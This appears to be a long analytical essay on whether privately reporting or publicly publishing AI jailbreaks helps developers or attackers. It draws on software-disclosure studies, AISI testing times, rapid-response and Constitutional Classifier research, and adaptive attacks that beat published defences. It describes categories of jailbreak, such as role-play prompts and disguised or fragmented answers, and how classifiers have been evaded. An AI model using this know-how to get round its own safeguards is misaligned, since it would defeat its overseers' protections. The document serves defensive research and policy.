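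In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in four widely used products. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for the Android operating system, but only two of the 57 flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a second finder. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their figures and RAND's to differences in data and method. They corrected their first version because it had counted some cases in which Google's automated testing system duplicated its own reports.

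These rates are low, but they would be near zero if the supply of flaws were practically infinite and every flaw were equally easy to find. Rescorla thought a rediscovery rate of zero was unrealistic. He suspected that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while the rest are so numerous that finding some hardly reduces the number left.

Ozment suggested that different people find the same software flaws partly because they use similar tools and, when somebody discovers a new class of flaw, look for examples of it in the same popular products. People looking for jailbreaks read the same papers and forums, so their findings probably overlap too. But the overlap rates for software don't necessarily apply to jailbreaks, because they depend on how many people are searching and how long a flaw stays unfixed.

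### Why an infinite pool can still run low

An attacker doesn't care which jailbreak works. Blocking one helps if the attacker then has to search longer for another, which depends on how much of the attacker's chance of success came from the blocked one.

Suppose there are infinitely many types of working attack and attackers try things at random. Each try has a 2.5 per cent chance of hitting on the first type, a 1.25 per cent chance of hitting on the second, and half as much chance for each later type. Together these chances add up to 5 per cent, so an attacker needs 20 tries on average to find a working attack. If the developer blocks the first type, the average rises to 40. If it blocks the first ten, the average rises to 20,480, even though infinitely many types still work.

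If the same 5 per cent were instead spread evenly over a million types, each type would succeed once in 20 million tries, so blocking ten of them would barely lower the attacker's success rate. The developer would have to block half a million to double the number of tries an attacker needs.

| Types blocked | Average tries if each type is half as likely as the last | Average tries if a million types are equally likely |
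|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 20.00002 |
| 5 | 640 | 20.0001 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 20.0002 |

Fixes work much better in the first case, even though the first pool is infinite and the second is finite. The types in an infinite pool can't all be equally likely if their chances add up to 5 per cent, because equal chances would add up to either zero or infinity. Some types must be more common than others, so a developer that blocked enough of the common ones could push the attacker's remaining chance as low as it liked. But that might require blocking far more types than anyone could ever report.

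The first case also requires the later types to be harder to find or less effective, not just less popular. Suppose half of all tries use the first type because it is fashionable, a quarter use the second, and so on, but every type works 5 per cent of the time. Fixing the first type then lowers attackers' success rate only until they notice that it no longer works and switch to the others, which still work 5 per cent of the time.

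How much the extra tries hinder an attacker also depends on how hard they are to make. At one cent each, 20,480 tries cost about $205, which would stop very few people. But if the developer closes an account after ten failed tries, the attacker needs about 2,000 accounts. Someone with one account and ten tries has a 40 per cent chance of success before any fixes, 22 per cent after one fix and 0.05 per cent after ten.

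### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a mathematical proof to argue that no finite set of guardrails, his term for safeguards, can stop every prompt it should stop. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026.

It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses a later version, by Gregory Chaitin, that concerns the length of computer programs. The main steps are these:

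1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest, but adding harmless text to it would produce a longer prompt that is still forbidden.
2. Choose a number *n*, and take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
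3. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n*. It would then output a prompt that, according to the checker, no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any of these prompts, even though it is true of infinitely many.

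Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails. He extends the result to real models, which limit prompt length but still accept far more prompts than anyone could test.

The conclusion doesn't obviously follow from the four steps. The checker can't verify a certain truth about the length of programs, but a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could produce it. Nobody could jailbreak a model that refused every request, though it would be useless. The practical claim is still plausible for useful models, and Anthropic accepts something close to it.

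Even if the conclusion is correct, the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, as Vassilev points out. Finding one could take ten minutes or ten thousand years. The number of possible prompts also doesn't determine how many fixes a developer needs. There are infinitely many ways to add harmless text to a forbidden prompt, but a single classifier that recognises the original request despite the added text handles them all.

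Vassilev sees value in fixes. He wants developers to keep looking for new attacks and updating their guardrails, because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. In NIST's announcement, he describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". To know whether developers can reach that state, someone has to measure how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find.

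### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, which Davies calls "a pretty rough metric". The rise he reported, from ten minutes to seven hours, came from tests of two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the testers broke the first system with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the second.

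The fortyfold increase therefore comes from comparing the time it takes to copy an attack with the time it takes to devise one. AISI doesn't say how long its testers would have needed to devise a new attack on the first system. If that would also have taken seven hours, new jailbreaks had not become any harder to find. But the comparison suggests that blocking a known attack is useful even if it doesn't deplete the supply of jailbreaks, because attackers who would have copied it must spend hours devising a new one or find another to copy. Rescorla's argument doesn't cover this benefit, since it concerns flaws that attackers don't yet know about.

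*Policy Pulse* reports that in 2026 AISI still needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that would get OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biological misuse, so the two are not directly comparable.

Testing of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, better shows what happens after a fix. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety report on the model, says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If a few types of attack had accounted for most of AISI's chance of success, later rounds should have been much slower. Penligent doesn't give the time for each round, so they may have been, but the fixes evidently didn't stop AISI from finding more jailbreaks.

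Claude Fable 5 seems to have been considerably harder to break. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards in the weeks before launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak when access was suspended in June.

Suppose that 3,000 of those hours went into looking for a universal jailbreak, and that every hour had the same chance of success. At an average of one per 1,000 hours, testers would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none, so the real rate was probably lower. The calculation is generous to Anthropic, however, because testers who repeat each other's ideas learn less from each extra hour, and some of the time probably went on narrower attacks. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak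 eventually, and said it aimed to make such jailbreaks very expensive to produce.

Automated tests of Fable 5 suggest that some of the easiest attacks no longer work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed. Most of the successes came from attacks that the software kept adjusting in response to the model's answers. This is roughly the result a developer would want from blocking the common types, because an attacker now has to search for something that works.

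Other leading models were much weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. This was probably the research behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its testers broke the two weakest models for less than $300 each but found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

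When a model has a hundred easy jailbreaks, blocking one will hardly inconvenience an attacker. But the model may have far fewer separate weaknesses than jailbreaks. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a hundred jailbreaks could all be combinations of a few techniques. If so, a fix that disabled one technique would block many jailbreaks.

The answer therefore seems to differ by model. In the two weakest models, easily found jailbreaks are so plentiful that fixing them one at a time resembles the even case in the table. The difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is more encouraging, but it doesn't establish that each further fix would add to that difficulty. GPT-5.6 is the least clear case, because AISI kept finding jailbreaks between fixes, while FAR.AI's lower-effort attacks failed on the released model.

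Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does the searching, an attacker pays for computing time and replacement accounts instead of a specialist's hours. Getting around a fix might then cost an attacker only a few dollars instead of taking a specialist another day, unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the accounts.

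### Reports or better classifiers

Even where jailbreaks have clearly become harder to find, private reports may not be the reason. AISI credits the improvement to changes that developers made together: new forms of safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' targeted investment, and adds that attackers' methods have become more sophisticated.

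In criticizing Rescorla's data, Ozment argued that the usual methods for estimating how many flaws remain work only if the software stays largely the same, apart from the fixes, and if researchers account for the effort that goes into finding flaws. AISI's comparison accounts for effort, but it involves two different systems. The second may have been harder to break because of a better classifier that its developer would have built even without outside reports. Fable 5's resistance is equally hard to attribute, since Anthropic also gave it a wider safety margin than earlier models.

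The two explanations overlap, because developers can use reported jailbreaks to train their classifiers. A report may therefore help in ways that retesting only the original attack wouldn't reveal. But an outside report may add little to the examples that developers generate themselves.

A developer could separate these effects with three copies of the same model. It would leave the first copy's safeguards unchanged, train the second's on a batch of outside reports, and train the third's on the same number of attacks generated in-house. Equally skilled testers who hadn't seen either batch would then try to jailbreak each copy. If the second copy took longer to break than the first, the reports had helped. If it also took longer than the third, outsiders had contributed something the developer couldn't easily produce itself.

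The repeated tests of GPT-5.6 were a step in this direction, because AISI tested the same model as OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported. But OpenAI may have made other changes between rounds, and AISI's testers could use what they had learned in earlier rounds.

Herr and colleagues note that a software company's patches may reduce the total number of flaws or merely keep pace with new ones. A new AI model can similarly be vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor resisted, for example because it understands a language or code that its classifier doesn't. Developers can reduce this danger by testing each new model on the attacks in old reports, so a report may remain useful after the model it concerned is retired.

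### Estimating the pool from duplicate reports

Duplicate reports offer a way to measure depletion more directly. Suppose two teams attack the same model separately. One finds 40 working attacks and the other finds 50, and 10 attacks are on both lists. The second team has found 10 of the first team's 40 attacks, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of the whole pool as well, its 50 attacks imply a total of about 200:

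40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

The teams have found 80 different attacks between them, so about 120 would remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- Every attack is equally easy to find.
- The teams work independently, without sharing ideas or dividing up the territory.
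- The model and its safeguards stay the same throughout, so that no attacks enter or leave the pool.
- Judges can tell whether two reports describe the same attack.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose there are ten obvious attacks that both teams always find, and 10,000 obscure ones. The first team finds 30 of the obscure attacks and the second finds 40, almost certainly with little or no overlap. Their lists would again contain 40 and 50 attacks, with about 10 in common, so the formula would still give about 200, but the real pool would be about 50 times as large. Rescorla suspected that software has this mixture of obvious and obscure flaws, and the same may well be true of jailbreaks.

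Other errors push the estimate up by reducing the number of duplicates. This happens if the teams deliberately avoid each other's methods, or if judges treat small changes in wording as new attacks. With only ten duplicates, chance also affects the estimate. Six duplicates would have given an estimate of about 333, and fifteen about 133.

The share of duplicates is more useful than the estimated total for deciding whether fixes are worthwhile. Ten of the second team's 50 attacks were already on the first team's list. If the second team's finds are typical of what attackers would find, blocking everything on the first list would stop about a fifth of attackers' finds. An attacker who previously needed 20 tries would then need 25. This calculation holds even if some attacks are easier to find than others, and whether the pool contains 200 attacks or 10,000.

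It would also distinguish the two cases in the table. If each type is half as likely as the one before, the ten most common types account for about 99.9 per cent of successes, so a developer that knew about those ten would find that nearly every new success was a duplicate. If a million types are equally likely, a developer that knew about ten of them would find almost no duplicates.

The second team has to test a version of the model without the fixes, because it can't rediscover attacks that the developer has blocked. Software researchers face a similar restriction, since duplicate reports largely stop once a patch is public. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping an unfixed copy for approved testers, or by comparing reports that arrive before it makes a fix. But a bounty that pays only the first person to find an attack gives everyone else little reason to send in the duplicates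 the developer would need.

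## Can one report block many attacks?

A jailbreak report is more useful if the fix also stops attacks that nobody has reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of attacks after the developer has seen a few examples. The experiments behind this claim support only the narrower claim that one example can be enough to block most versions of the same technique, at least until attackers adapt to the fix.

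### From a report to a fix

A developer that receives a jailbreak can train a safety classifier to recognise it. The work has five steps:

1. Staff repeat the attack to confirm that it works, measure how often it succeeds and look for the cause.
2. A language model writes many variants of the attack, with different wording and different harmful requests, so that the classifier doesn't just learn the wording of the original.
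3. Staff train the classifier on these variants and on harmless requests. It gives each request or answer a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold.
4. Staff test the classifier on attacks and harmless requests that were not in its training data. A lower threshold blocks more of both, so a high rate of blocked attacks means little unless the developer also counts the harmless requests it blocks.
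5. The developer deploys the classifier and watches for mistakes and for new versions of the attack.

The first step sometimes makes the others unnecessary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak of an Anthropic system. The cause was an ordinary bug that let the system keep sending text briefly after its classifier had flagged an answer. A programmer can fix that without retraining anything.

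How much a fix achieves depends on whether it blocks a string, a technique or a class. A string is the exact text of one prompt, and an attacker can get around a block on it by changing a few words. A technique is a method that works with many wordings, so blocking it forces the attacker to find another method. A class is a group of techniques that exploit the same weakness, such as all the ways of disguising an answer so a filter doesn't recognise it.

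### The rapid-response experiments

The claim about a few examples comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had broken some new defences within hours of their release, so Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack.

The study tested six published techniques on three models, each with a classifier that checked incoming requests. It gave the defences as little as one successful example of each technique and used a language model to write 1,000 variants per technique. It then tested the models again with new harmful requests, using both the same techniques and altered forms that imitated an attacker adjusting a known technique to a new defence.

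Retraining the classifier worked best. Training on one example of each technique cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent for those techniques and 93.6 per cent for the altered ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

Much of the improvement came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they added all the variants. A developer can therefore make up for having few reports by using more computing time on each one.

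They also had a language model write text-matching rules that block any request containing certain patterns of characters. After one example, these rules cut the success rate of the original techniques by a factor of more than 15, but they worked much less well against the altered forms. A developer that tested the rules only on close copies of the reported attack would have overestimated how well they worked.

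Peng and colleagues use "class" to mean something closer to a single technique and its variants. Their defences had an example of each of the six techniques, so the experiment couldn't test whether an example of one technique protects against another. They also prepared the altered attacks in advance, and nobody then tried to defeat the retrained classifier. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

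Rapid response also relies on the first few successful attacks doing little damage. If a single answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, a fix that arrives after that answer is too late. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure and bug bounties so that developers learn of jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them.

### How quickly a classifier goes out of date

Attackers' habits change even when nobody is targeting a particular classifier. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks initially and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

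They then retrained a detector every week on its own labels for the latest requests, without new human labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. The jailbreaks people shared in 2023 evidently changed slowly enough for old examples to help detect newer ones.

However, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts also fails when a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, because if it mistakes the attack for a harmless request, it is then trained to repeat that mistake. For those cases, the researchers built a second system, which tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other harmful questions. It was less accurate overall but caught some new attacks that the first had missed. A private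 report can also reveal attacks that a detector missed, and is probably most useful when the jailbreak is unlike anything the developer has trained on.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also train a classifier before anyone reports an attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that starts with written rules about what the company's model may discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Software then translates and rewords them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results, one to check requests and one to check answers as the model writes them.

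In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get ten questions about weapons answered. No jailbreak in the 113 reports got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product.

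A more usable version of the classifier cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. Sharma and colleagues had kept some of the techniques in this test out of the training data, so it is better evidence that a classifier can block techniques it was not trained on than the rapid-response experiments are. The new version needed 23.7 per cent more computing than an unguarded model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

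People eventually broke the classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have retrained them after the first signs of trouble.

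### Redesigning the classifier to block a class

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could break harmful content into pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer. The system was vulnerable because it checked requests and answers separately, and a disguised answer may look harmless to a classifier that can't see the request.

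Anthropic built an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request, instead of training the old classifiers on each new disguise as somebody reported it. Cunningham and colleagues didn't have to train it specially, because their existing request classifier worked well in the new role. The redesign is a fix for a class of attacks, since it makes many disguises harder to use, including ones nobody has tried yet.

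The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so a classifier that needed less compute first picked out suspicious conversations for it to check. In the final version, the first check reuses signals from inside the model and passes on only about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got a model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

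| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

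The final version clearly takes much less compute to run, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate they would have found about four, so the difference may be partly luck. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty's terms and questions changed between rounds.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent Anthropic reported in 2025. The improvement is smaller in the paper's table, where the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent when rebuilt for the comparison.

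Despite the zeros in the table, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that getting past a classifier can make the answers worse. Two attacks that disguised their content cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. The gap between those two scores worried them because it suggests attackers could find disguises that damage the answers less.

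### The fix for Fable 5

After a jailbreak report from Amazon led to the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. This is a rare public example of a fix for one reported jailbreak in a leading product. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user can still get an answer.

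Anthropic doesn't report how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. At launch, Fable 5's filters were already almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic's 99 per cent figure covers only attempts that use Amazon's technique. If attackers succeed equally often with ten techniques, blocking 99 per cent of attempts that use one of them cuts total successes by about 10 per cent, and by less once attackers switch to the other nine. With a thousand equally successful techniques, the same 99 per cent block rate would cut total successes by only about 0.1 per cent.

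It's also unclear how much the test attempts differed from the prompts in Amazon's report. If they were close copies, the figure may show only that Anthropic blocked particular wordings. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour described in the report, so it may detect the kind of help a user wants regardless of wording and stop some other techniques too. That would also explain why it catches more ordinary debugging. But Anthropic would have to test it on other techniques to find out.

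A developer may be able to reduce unnecessary refusals later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting its biology classifier's rules with advice from experts, creating new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent, and that the classifier still generally caught harmful ones. After a serious report, a developer could likewise block too much at first and narrow the block once it has better training data, though ordinary users would face extra refusals until then.

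### When testers adapt to the defence

Defences often look strong because their designers tested them only on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve published defences. For most of these, the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

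Ten of the twelve defences were mainly against prompt injection. The other two were designed for jailbreaks, and both were developed using known or automatically generated attacks in order to resist new ones. Adapted attacks beat one of them 98 per cent of the time and the other every time. The testers also attacked four filters, which work much like safety classifiers. They beat three of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts and the fourth in 71 per cent.

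Nasr and colleagues explain that a defence trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn little about attacks outside that set, which are the ones an attacker will look for. In earlier work on image recognition, the training that held up best used new attacks generated against the model as it learned. After a jailbreak report, a developer could similarly attack its new classifier, add the successful attacks to the training data, and repeat the process before release.

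These results don't apply directly to Constitutional Classifiers, which were not among the twelve. Three of the four filters were much smaller models, and the automated attacks received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues also used plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. A company can hide the scores and close accounts that make too many attempts. The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers could also adapt their attacks, and still needed about 30 hours to find the one high-risk jailbreak in the final version.

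The fall from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent in Anthropic's automated test is less convincing, because the test's attacks did not adapt to the classifier's responses. The result may still be a good guide to how the classifier handles people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

A 2025 contest drew more than 500 human participants, who between them defeated every defence they attacked. On a subset of the tests where both took part, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the humans collectively succeeded every time. Automated tools have improved since, but the result suggests that outside finders can contribute attacks a developer's own software would miss.

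### What a developer needs from a report

A working example is the most useful thing a finder can send. It lets the developer reproduce the attack, generate variants and check that the fix works. Peng and colleagues got good results with only one example of each technique. A few more examples help if the developer keeps them out of the training data and uses them to test the fix.

A clear description of the technique may be enough to train the classifier. Anthropic's automated system already turns descriptions of known techniques into new attacks. But a developer that receives only a description has to build a working version to test its fix, and that version may be weaker than the finder's. If the classifier blocks the weaker version, the developer may wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

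Knowing only an attack's category is rarely enough to fix a particular jailbreak. The category can help with a redesign, as it did when Anthropic decided to check requests and answers together, but Anthropic had found the weakness behind that change by studying attacks that worked. A finder who reports only that a model is vulnerable to a well-known category tells the developer little it doesn't already know.

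### Whether publication adds defenders

Publishing a jailbreak makes it available to people who would never receive a private report. Piet and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and a Saudi research institute, built their detector partly from archived copies of a website where users had posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Peng and colleagues used a public toolkit of attacks. Companies that make their own filters but are too small to be on any developer's mailing list can use the same material.

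Nasr and colleagues give another reason for publishing. They acknowledge that people could misuse their attack methods, but think withholding them would be more dangerous because developers would go on deploying defences that only appeared to work. Their results make this a serious argument for publishing ways to test defences. The argument is weaker for publishing a prompt that currently works on a particular product, since researchers can test a new defence without it.

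An embargo of a few months would have done little harm to any of this research. The jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' 2025 study dated from 2023, and Peng and colleagues used techniques already in the literature.

Publishing a jailbreak can even alert the model's developer. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public forums, if the jailbreaks elicit information related to biological threats. Anthropic can train on these as easily as on privately reported ones, but by then anyone who has seen the post can use them too.

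## Does publishing a jailbreak help attackers?

Publishing a jailbreak shows it to attackers as well as developers, but it doesn't always help the attackers. Publication does harm when people who had no working jailbreak use the published one before the developer blocks it and get something they couldn't have got elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured all of these conditions for jailbreaks, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on software.

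### Attacks on software after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied about four years of download records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec security products. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the records for those files. If a file had appeared before its flaw became public, attackers had been using the flaw in secret. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

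After the flaws were disclosed, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws also rose sharply, which Bilge and Dumitras attribute mainly to attackers reusing exploits already known to work. A jailbreak would presumably spread in much the same way once somebody posted it.

The size of the increase is uncertain, though. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards, so part of the increase may come from the change in method. They also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, so some of the increase might have happened without disclosure.

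Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, did have such a group. They used records from 14 honeypots, computers that have no legitimate users and exist only to attract attacks. The records covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They looked for attacks on 328 flaws, some then still secret, and found attacks on 44.

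They then compared how attacks on published and secret flaws changed from one period to the next. Publication was associated with 0.74 more attacks per day on each honeypot. However, all the increase came from the first three of eight comparisons, which were very imprecise, and the other five averaged close to zero. A second calculation, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, gave an increase of only 0.11. The two methods also gave opposite results on whether patching a published flaw reduced or increased attacks.

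In a later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders had fully disclosed with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but their total volume was no higher.

Publication can also make vendors act faster, a benefit that has to be weighed against any extra attacks. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study, which two of them wrote with other researchers, that found vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came early.

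### Which findings depend on slow patching

Arora and colleagues use a simple model of an attacker's decision that helps to show which of these results apply to jailbreaks. Let *n* be the share of computers that have a flaw, and θ the share of those that their owners have patched. An attack on a random computer then succeeds with probability *n*(1 − θ). Suppose an attacker gains ρ from each success, pays *c* for each attempt and can make at most κ attempts. Attacking is worthwhile if

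κ × [ρ*n*(1 − θ) − *c*] > *C*₀

where *C*₀ is the cost of developing or obtaining a working exploit. Publication lowers *C*₀, and patching raises θ.

In software, θ rises slowly because millions of owners have to install the patch. When Bilge and Dumitras finished their study, 58 per cent of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws they studied were still detecting attacks, in some cases years after disclosure. If a fix works, a company that hosts its own model can raise θ from zero to nearly one for all its users at once. A hosted model therefore avoids much of the long run of attacks that follows the disclosure of a software flaw.

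Attackers also learn from software patches. In Arora and colleagues' data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days after when a patch was released at the same time. Silent fixes to a hosted model avoid this problem.

How quickly attackers take up a published method doesn't depend on slow patching. Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers went on to use, 42 per cent had exploits within 30 days of disclosure. People could probably take up a jailbreak much faster, since many jailbreaks only require copying a prompt.

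Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about total attack volume is less reassuring for hosted models than for computers that stay vulnerable for years. On those computers, an attack that comes six months early may replace a later one that would also have succeeded. On a hosted model, the later attack would have failed because the flaw had been fixed, so bringing it forward adds a successful attack even if the number of attempts stays the same.

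### How long jailbreaks last on criminal forums

Published jailbreaks used to work very well. Ackles and Whitson cite research finding that "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a widely shared role-play jailbreak, initially succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how offenders have fared since then. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI, found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. Forum users had some early success with jailbreaks, but since late 2024 they have struggled to find methods that work, and most of those stop working within a week. When Hughes and colleagues extended the study to July 2026, users still wanted to jailbreak models but needed increasingly elaborate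 methods.

A week is long enough to get a single answer, but someone who relies on a jailbroken model for daily work needs a new method every few days and would gain more from a steady supply of published jailbreaks than from any one of them.

Hughes and colleagues found little evidence that jailbreaks had turned beginners into capable hackers. Until late 2024, sellers often advertised "Dark AI", models supposedly stripped of their safeguards. But users mostly discussed how to get free access, and they reported that the models rarely wrote usable code without expert help. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak. Skilled programmers mostly wanted help with routine coding, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

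These forums are a better guide to small-time fraud than to professional crime, and people with a method that works well have a reason not to advertise it. But Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of chat histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Talos found hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models and easily getting past the safeguards. Both findings may be right, because Talos studied people who were already using AI tools in their work, while Hughes and colleagues also read posts by people who had tried and given up.

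### Where offenders get their methods

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Boko Haram as evidence that malicious groups already use jailbreaks. This example evidently comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of one faction said foreign jihadists came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use and jailbreak AI models. About 30 to 50 people attended one session. ASIS International also reports that the Islamic State group supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and that Boko Haram's factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people.

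The commanders learned to jailbreak in private lessons, so a ban on publishing jailbreaks wouldn't have stopped trainers who already knew how. Those trainers may still have learned some methods from public posts. When a model refused, trained users could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts, so they depended less on any one jailbreak.

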